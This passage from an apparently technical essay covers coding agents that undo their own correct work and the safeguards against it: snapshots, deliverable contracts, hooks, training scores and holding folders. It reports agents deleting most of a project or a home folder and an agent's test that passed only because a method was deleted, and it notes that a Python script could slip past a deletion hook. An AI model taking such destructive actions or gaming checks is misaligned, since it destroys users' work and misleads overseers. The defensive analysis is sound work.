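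However, a person who reports a bug usually wants it to stay fixed. Dong and colleagues also interviewed 15 experienced engineers, one of whom called tests a "second tier of documentation" for people who work on the code later. If the agent deletes a good test, the user may not find out until the bug returns.

The two sides are mostly talking about different files. In the invoice task, the difference can be a single line:

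```
print(total(invoice))             # someone has to read the result
assert total(invoice) == 1.00     # fails by itself if the bug returns
```

A script with only the first line is no longer needed once the agent has read the number. A file with the second line stays useful if it fails on the old code and passes on the new. It should also check what the program does. Kimi K3's test in RepoClean could fail, but it only checked that the agent had deleted a method. An agent that is unsure should keep the test and mention it, since the user can delete a file in a few seconds.

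### A request that changes halfway

*Serving a Revisable World* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent changing an API, the set of commands through which other programs use the code. Partway through, the user asks it to keep the existing API and change only the code behind it. Work on the old plan is then obsolete, but what the agent has read about the repository is still useful. The paper is about how a server should stop and reuse the model's computation, but an agent also has to separate its obsolete files from those that are still useful.

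Suppose the agent has half built the currency option for the billing program when the user says, "Leave the currencies for now, just fix the rounding." The agent should certainly keep the rounding fix. It is less obvious what it should do with the currency code. Half-finished code can break tests and confuse the next reader, and the user no longer wants it in the program. But "for now" suggests the user may ask for it later, and if the agent had deleted the code, it would have to start again. Moving the code to a separate branch takes it out of the program without losing it. If the user had said the idea was a mistake, deleting the code would be reasonable.

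A narrow change to a request can also affect work the user did not mention. If `report.csv` has a currency column, the agent has to regenerate the report. Rosen and Rosen's approach would help because it records which documents depend on which, so the system rebuilds only the affected ones.

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle new instructions during a task. They interrupted six models about 60% of the way through 165 web tasks to add a requirement, correct a mistake or withdraw a detail. After a correction, Claude Opus 4.5 met the corrected request in more than half of the tasks within about 15 further actions. Most models almost never met it if they did not receive the correction. Agents can therefore follow new instructions, though far from reliably. But the researchers designed the interruptions never to invalidate earlier progress,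 so the results don't show whether an agent removes the right work when a user withdraws part of a request.

### When the agent should ask

Under the rule files that Dong and colleagues studied, agents should ask when a request is ambiguous or an action has high stakes, and infer the answer when little is at stake. A rough calculation supports this. Let `p` be the chance that the user wants the item, `L` the harm from deleting it by mistake, and `K` the harm from leaving it by mistake.

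```
expected cost of deleting = p · L
expected cost of keeping  = (1 − p) · K
```

An agent should ask whether to delete a file only if the question would take less of the user's time than either keeping or deleting the file would on average. An unwanted `report.csv` takes the user about ten seconds to deal with, so keeping it wastes at most ten seconds on average. If the user would need thirty seconds to read and answer a question, the agent should keep the file and mention it, however unsure it is.

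The fix that breaks the export, however, is worth asking the user about. If either wrong choice would waste an hour and the agent has no idea which one the user prefers, guessing wastes 30 minutes on average, while asking takes one minute.

Asking too often takes time and can also lead users to turn on automatic approval. Zhong and colleagues name automatic approval as a cause in 80 of the 290 reports, and they explain that some users turn it on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. One Cursor user switched off deletion protection so that the agent could clear duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. In 31 reports, some of them among those 80, the prompts showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

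A useful question therefore describes the effect: "The rounding fix makes the export reject some invoices. Keep the fix, revert it, or change the export?" Under one of the rule files, each question should come with two to four suggested answers, and the agent should not ask if it can find the answer with its tools. The agent can also ask about a category, such as whether to keep new tests, instead of asking about each file. Lindner and colleagues mention a similar, older method in which an AI system selects the most informative questions to ask a human overseer about which features of its environment it may change.

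Sen gives the KISS Sorcar agent a tool for asking the user, but instructs it in the prompt to search the internet when a task is ambiguous, because questions interrupt the work. The agent can learn how tax rules treat rounding this way, but not whether this user wants to keep `report.csv`.

Often nobody is there to answer the agent, because it is working overnight or the user has turned questions off. If leaving something in place does no harm in the meantime, the agent should keep it and say so in its final message.

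## What keeps an agent from undoing its result?

An agent that asks those five questions can still answer them wrongly, especially late in a long session. Other safeguards depend less on its judgement, because the harness applies them or the developer has trained them into the model. Some make lost work recoverable, and others make the loss visible. Users generally need both, because they have to notice that a file is gone before they can restore it.

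### Saving a checkpoint when the tests pass

The harness runs the agent's commands, so it can detect test runs. Whenever a test command succeeds and files have changed since the last checkpoint, the harness saves a copy of the project. If the agent later overwrites its fix, the harness or the user can restore that copy.

The harness would normally recognise a success by the command's exit code, which is 0 when the command succeeded. But agents often shorten long test output with a command like `pytest | tail -20`, and by default the shell then reports the exit code of `tail`, which succeeds even if every test failed. An agent may also run only one test file, so the harness could save a version that fails all the others. The harness could run the whole suite itself before saving, but on a large project that takes a long time.

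Kim and colleagues rebuilt five correct fixes from failed runs in which the agent had made each fix and then spoiled it. A checkpoint would have preserved these fixes if the agent had run a passing test before spoiling each one. But Yang and colleagues gained at most 0.4 percentage points by restoring the last version that had passed the agent's own tests.

In about 30% of the runs that Yang and colleagues studied, a wrong fix passed the agent's own tests. The harness would save such a fix too. Suppose a harness always submits the checkpoint, and 70 of 100 runs succeed. If letting the agent continue would have broken 4 of the correct fixes and repaired 9 of the wrong ones, 75 runs would have succeeded. If it would have broken 10 and repaired 5, 65 would have succeeded. Yang and colleagues found some models that repaired more fixes than they broke and others that broke more than they repaired,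 so a harness should save checkpoints automatically but restore one only when it has a reason, such as a test that passes on the checkpoint and fails on the final version.

These checkpoints protect the other two forms of result less well. In the invoice task, the agent generates `report.csv` after the rounding test has passed, so the checkpoint doesn't contain the report. With the currency option, the checkpoint could preserve the damage, because the older euro test fails while the faulty option is in the program and passes once the agent deletes it. A harness that saves only passing versions would therefore save the program only without the option.

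### A snapshot after every step

A harness can avoid relying on tests by saving the files after every step. Git suits this because it stores identical content only once. Committing to the project's own repository would fill the user's history with hundreds of entries, though, so the harness can keep a second repository outside the project and point it at the same files:

```
git init --bare ../invoice-snapshots
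git --git-dir=../invoice-snapshots --work-tree=. add -A
git --git-dir=../invoice-snapshots --work-tree=. commit -m "step 12"
```

The harness runs the first line once and the other two after each step. `--git-dir` sets where git keeps the history, and `--work-tree` sets which files it records. If the agent runs `git reset --hard` in the project, the project's files change, but the earlier snapshots don't. The snapshots would also survive a rewrite of the project's history, because they are in a different repository.

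Suppose the agent creates `report.csv` at step 15 and deletes it with `git clean -fd` at step 20. The snapshot from step 19 still has the report, and one command copies it back. But the user has to look for it. A comparison of the first and last snapshots would not mention the report at all, since it existed neither at the start nor at the end. This command finds it by listing every file that disappeared between one snapshot and the next:

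```
git --git-dir=../invoice-snapshots log --diff-filter=D --name-only
```

The list will also contain `repro.py` and every other scratch file, so someone still has to recognise the report among them. If the agent deletes a feature line by line, the feature doesn't appear in the list, because its file still exists.

Snapshots can miss some files. `git add -A` skips files that match `.gitignore`, so it would leave out the report in a project that ignores `*.csv`. Adding `-f` includes ignored files, but that also brings in large build folders and files of passwords. Snapshots also miss any file that the agent creates and deletes within one step, and snapshots of the project folder don't cover a database or the user's other files. The snapshots themselves can also be deleted. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* describes the model wiping the entire home folder,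 which would have deleted any snapshots stored there.

A harness can record individual changes instead of copying whole states. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent that keeps an operation log of file changes for rollback. If such a log covers only edits made with the harness's own file tools, it will miss a `git checkout -- .` run in the shell, which a snapshot would catch. OpenDev gives its subagents the same undo manager as the main agent but doesn't save their messages. If a subagent deleted the report during a cleanup, the user might recover the file but be unable to find out why the subagent deleted it.

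The best evidence for snapshots is that Cim and colleagues' step-by-step records contained correct fixes that agents later broke. The researchers did not test whether access to such records helps users recover more work.

### A fixed list of deliverables

Snapshots don't distinguish between `report.csv` and `repro.py`. A list of deliverables records which of them the user wants, and it helps most if the agent can't later remove items from it without telling the user.

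*Apodex 1.1* builds this idea into its definition of a task. Each task has a "delivery contract" that states what the system must deliver, what constraints the deliverables must meet and how to judge whether the task is complete. The contract stays fixed throughout the task, even if the user sends a message about method or priorities, such as "look at the tax function first". If the user says "leave the currencies for now", that changes the requested outcome and starts a new contract, though the system may carry over files that are still valid. Under this definition, the agent must still deliver the report even if the file is in the way.

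A contract does not stop an agent from running `rm report.csv`, so a harness would have to enforce it. OpenDev lets users supply scripts, called hooks, that run before a tool call and can block it. A hook could refuse any `rm` command that names a listed file. `git clean -fd` names no files, so the hook would first have to do a dry run with `-n` to see what the command would delete. A Python program that deletes the report would probably get past the hook. Checking that the listed files still exist when the agent tries to finish is simpler, because the check doesn't depend on how a file disappeared.

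Checking that a file exists is a weak test of whether the user has what they asked for. An empty `report.csv` would pass, and so would `invoice.py` after the agent had reverted its fix. The list therefore needs entries about behaviour, for instance that three lines with a tax of 0.334 each add up to 1.00, or that an invoice in dollars prints "USD". Apodex's contracts allow such entries because their clauses can require tests, exact recalculation or human review.

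The timing of the list also matters. At the start of a task the agent may not know which files it will produce, and by the end it may have deleted one of them. It could start by listing the results the user requested, then add each file's name as it creates the file. But if the agent misreads the request, the list will contain the same mistake. An agent that took the report for an intermediate file would leave it off the list, and the harness would then let the agent delete it.

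Apodex's headline benchmark scores measure a complete system, including the model, its training and the harness, so they don't show how much the contract contributes.

### Training models to leave edits alone

OpenAI has tried to train the models themselves to avoid destructive actions. GPT-5.3-Codex was trained with a simulated user who made conflicting edits. OpenAI has used this training since at least November 2025, when its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) described it along with a new test of how well a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. The *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports the same training for GPT-5.2-Codex.

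The table adds results from a harder test that OpenAI reported from March 2026 onwards. Higher scores are better.

| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Reverts its own work perfectly | Preserves the user's work while reverting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | not reported | not reported |
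| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The scores in the "Avoids destructive actions" column rise over time, but it is hard to say how much of the rise comes from the training. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 0.05 higher than GPT-5.1-Codex, which scored 0.04 higher than the model before it. The largest increase, from 0.76 to 0.88, came with GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company also added instructions to the Codex command-line program at that point, telling the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing. The models differ in many other ways too, and the published scores do not compare the same model with and without the training.

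OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol without the extra cautionary instructions, and it scored 0.83. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, found it worrying that scores fell in this area, but welcomed the attempt to build the protection into the model instead of the prompt.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), destructive actions can be especially common when an agent has to revert files or clean up in a folder where users or other agents are also making changes. OpenAI therefore trained its agents to revert their own changes after long runs while leaving a simulated user's work alone.

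GPT-5.3-Codex scored only 0.08 on this test for preserving the user's work, although it had scored 0.88 for avoiding destructive actions. A model can evidently learn to leave a user's edits alone during ordinary coding and still destroy them when it has to separate them from its own. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the score for perfect reversion rose by 0.34, but the score for preserving the user's work rose by only 0.04.

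In this training, the model has to distinguish its own work from the user's, but cleanup requires it to distinguish wanted work from unwanted work. The agent made both `report.csv` and the rounding fix, and both are wanted. An agent with a perfect score would remove them cleanly if the user asked it to revert everything, as it should, but an agent can have that skill without knowing when to use it. The training could help by teaching models to keep track of what they have changed, but it could also make them more likely to revert their work unasked. OpenAI's scores don't show which effect is stronger, or whether either occurs.

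Nothing OpenAI reports here shows that its training protects an agent's own results. The combined score in the GPT-5.6 card comes closest, because it counts a run as a success only if the model solves the task without overwriting the user's data. A model that discarded its own fix would fail, but the score doesn't distinguish this from never finding a fix. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including those that lose data, in browsers and workplace software. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Both improvements are broad, and neither result separately measures damage to the agent's own work.

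A developer could train the missing skill by ending each task with a request to clean up, then grading the folder once the model has finished. In the invoice task, the model would earn the reward only if the fix, the report and the user's typo correction were still there and `repro.py` was gone.

### Checking the result after the cleanup

The order of the last few steps matters whether a developer is grading a model or a harness is deciding if the agent may stop. *Apodex 1.1* writes the outcome of a task as

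```
S_D = V_D(W_0, W_H, τ_H)
```

A verifier `V_D` judges the starting workspace `W_0`, the final workspace `W_H` and the trajectory `τ_H` against the delivery contract `D`. Its verdict `S_D` can be a list of separate checks. If an agent deletes the report in its last step, a verifier that checked the workspace one step earlier would still find the report and approve a result that the user never receives. Sen's final checklist for KISS Sorcar has this weakness.

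Keeping the check last is difficult because checks create files of their own. Running `pytest` usually leaves a `.pytest_cache` folder and compiled Python files. An agent told to leave a tidy folder will then clean up again, so its last deletion goes unchecked. A harness can prevent this by copying the finished folder and testing the copy. The original doesn't change after the check, so the user gets exactly the files that passed.

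Apodex distinguishes the final verifier from verifiers that the agent can call while it works. A call halfway through gives the agent useful feedback but doesn't cover later steps. In everyday use, the harness would run the final check when the agent declares it has finished, return any failures to the agent, and run the check again after the repair.

The checker should work from the user's original request and the final files. If it relied on the agent's summary, it would repeat the agent's mistakes about what the user wanted. For `report.csv`, the best check is to recalculate the totals with the repaired program and compare them with the file. That would catch a missing or empty report, or one that still had the old totals. The checker also needs any later messages from the user, or it may require a feature that the user has withdrawn.

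Wynter's study offers some evidence for such a check, since feature removals became rare once the checker also reported missing or empty files. But the features were other people's work, and the check did not detect when an agent deleted a validator but kept its file. A final check that only counts files would also miss such deletions.

### Moving files instead of deleting them

An agent that is unsure about a file can move it to a holding folder, from which the user can take it back:

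```
mkdir -p ../invoice-held
mv -n repro.py report.csv ../invoice-held/
```

On the same disk, `mv` only changes where the file is listed, so even a very large file moves almost instantly. The `-n` option stops `mv` from replacing a file of the same name already in the holding folder. Without it, the second `report.csv` an agent set aside would silently overwrite the first.

Mistakes do less harm when the agent moves files to a holding folder instead of deleting them. Before deleting `report.csv`, the agent had to be more than 99% sure that the user didn't want it. If the user can find the report in the holding folder within a minute, being about 86% sure is enough to move it. This assumes that the user notices the file is missing, that the agent's final message says where it went, and that the user reads the message.

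Moving a file also shows whether anything else needs it. If another program reads `report.csv` from the project folder, that program will fail while the file is still easy to put back.

A holding folder inside the project shows up in `git status`, and `git clean -fd` would delete it. The agent may not be able to write to a folder outside the project, because Codex's default sandbox, as OpenAI describes it, restricts file edits to the current workspace. The harness could move the files for the agent, which would also prevent the agent's own commands from emptying the folder by accident. The same applies to a snapshot repository. Someone eventually has to delete the held files, and the safest time is after the user has accepted the result.

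Holding folders work for whole files, but they don't help when an agent restores the old version of `invoice.py` or deletes the currency option line by line.

### Which safeguard covers which loss

The table marks where the studies provide evidence and where the case for a safeguard rests on reasoning about how it works.

| Safeguard | Reverting a correct fix | Deleting a wanted file | Removing a feature |
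|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint when tests pass | Evidence: restoring it gave a small gain | Reasoning: helps only if the file already existed | Reasoning: can preserve the removal if the tests pass only afterwards |
| Snapshot after every step | Evidence: step records contained fixes that agents later broke | Reasoning: recoverable, unless git ignores the file | Reasoning: recoverable, but easy to overlook |
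| Fixed list of deliverables | Reasoning: helps if the list includes a test of the fix | Reasoning: reveals a missing file that is on the list | Reasoning: helps if the list describes the feature |
| Training against reverting the user's edits | Evidence for the user's edits only | Evidence for the user's data only | No evidence |
| Final check after cleanup | Reasoning: helps if it tests the fix again | Reasoning: helps if the checker knows the user wants the file | Evidence: fewer removals when a checker reported missing files |
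| Holding folder | No effect | Reasoning: recoverable if the user knows where to look | No effect, unless the feature has its own file |
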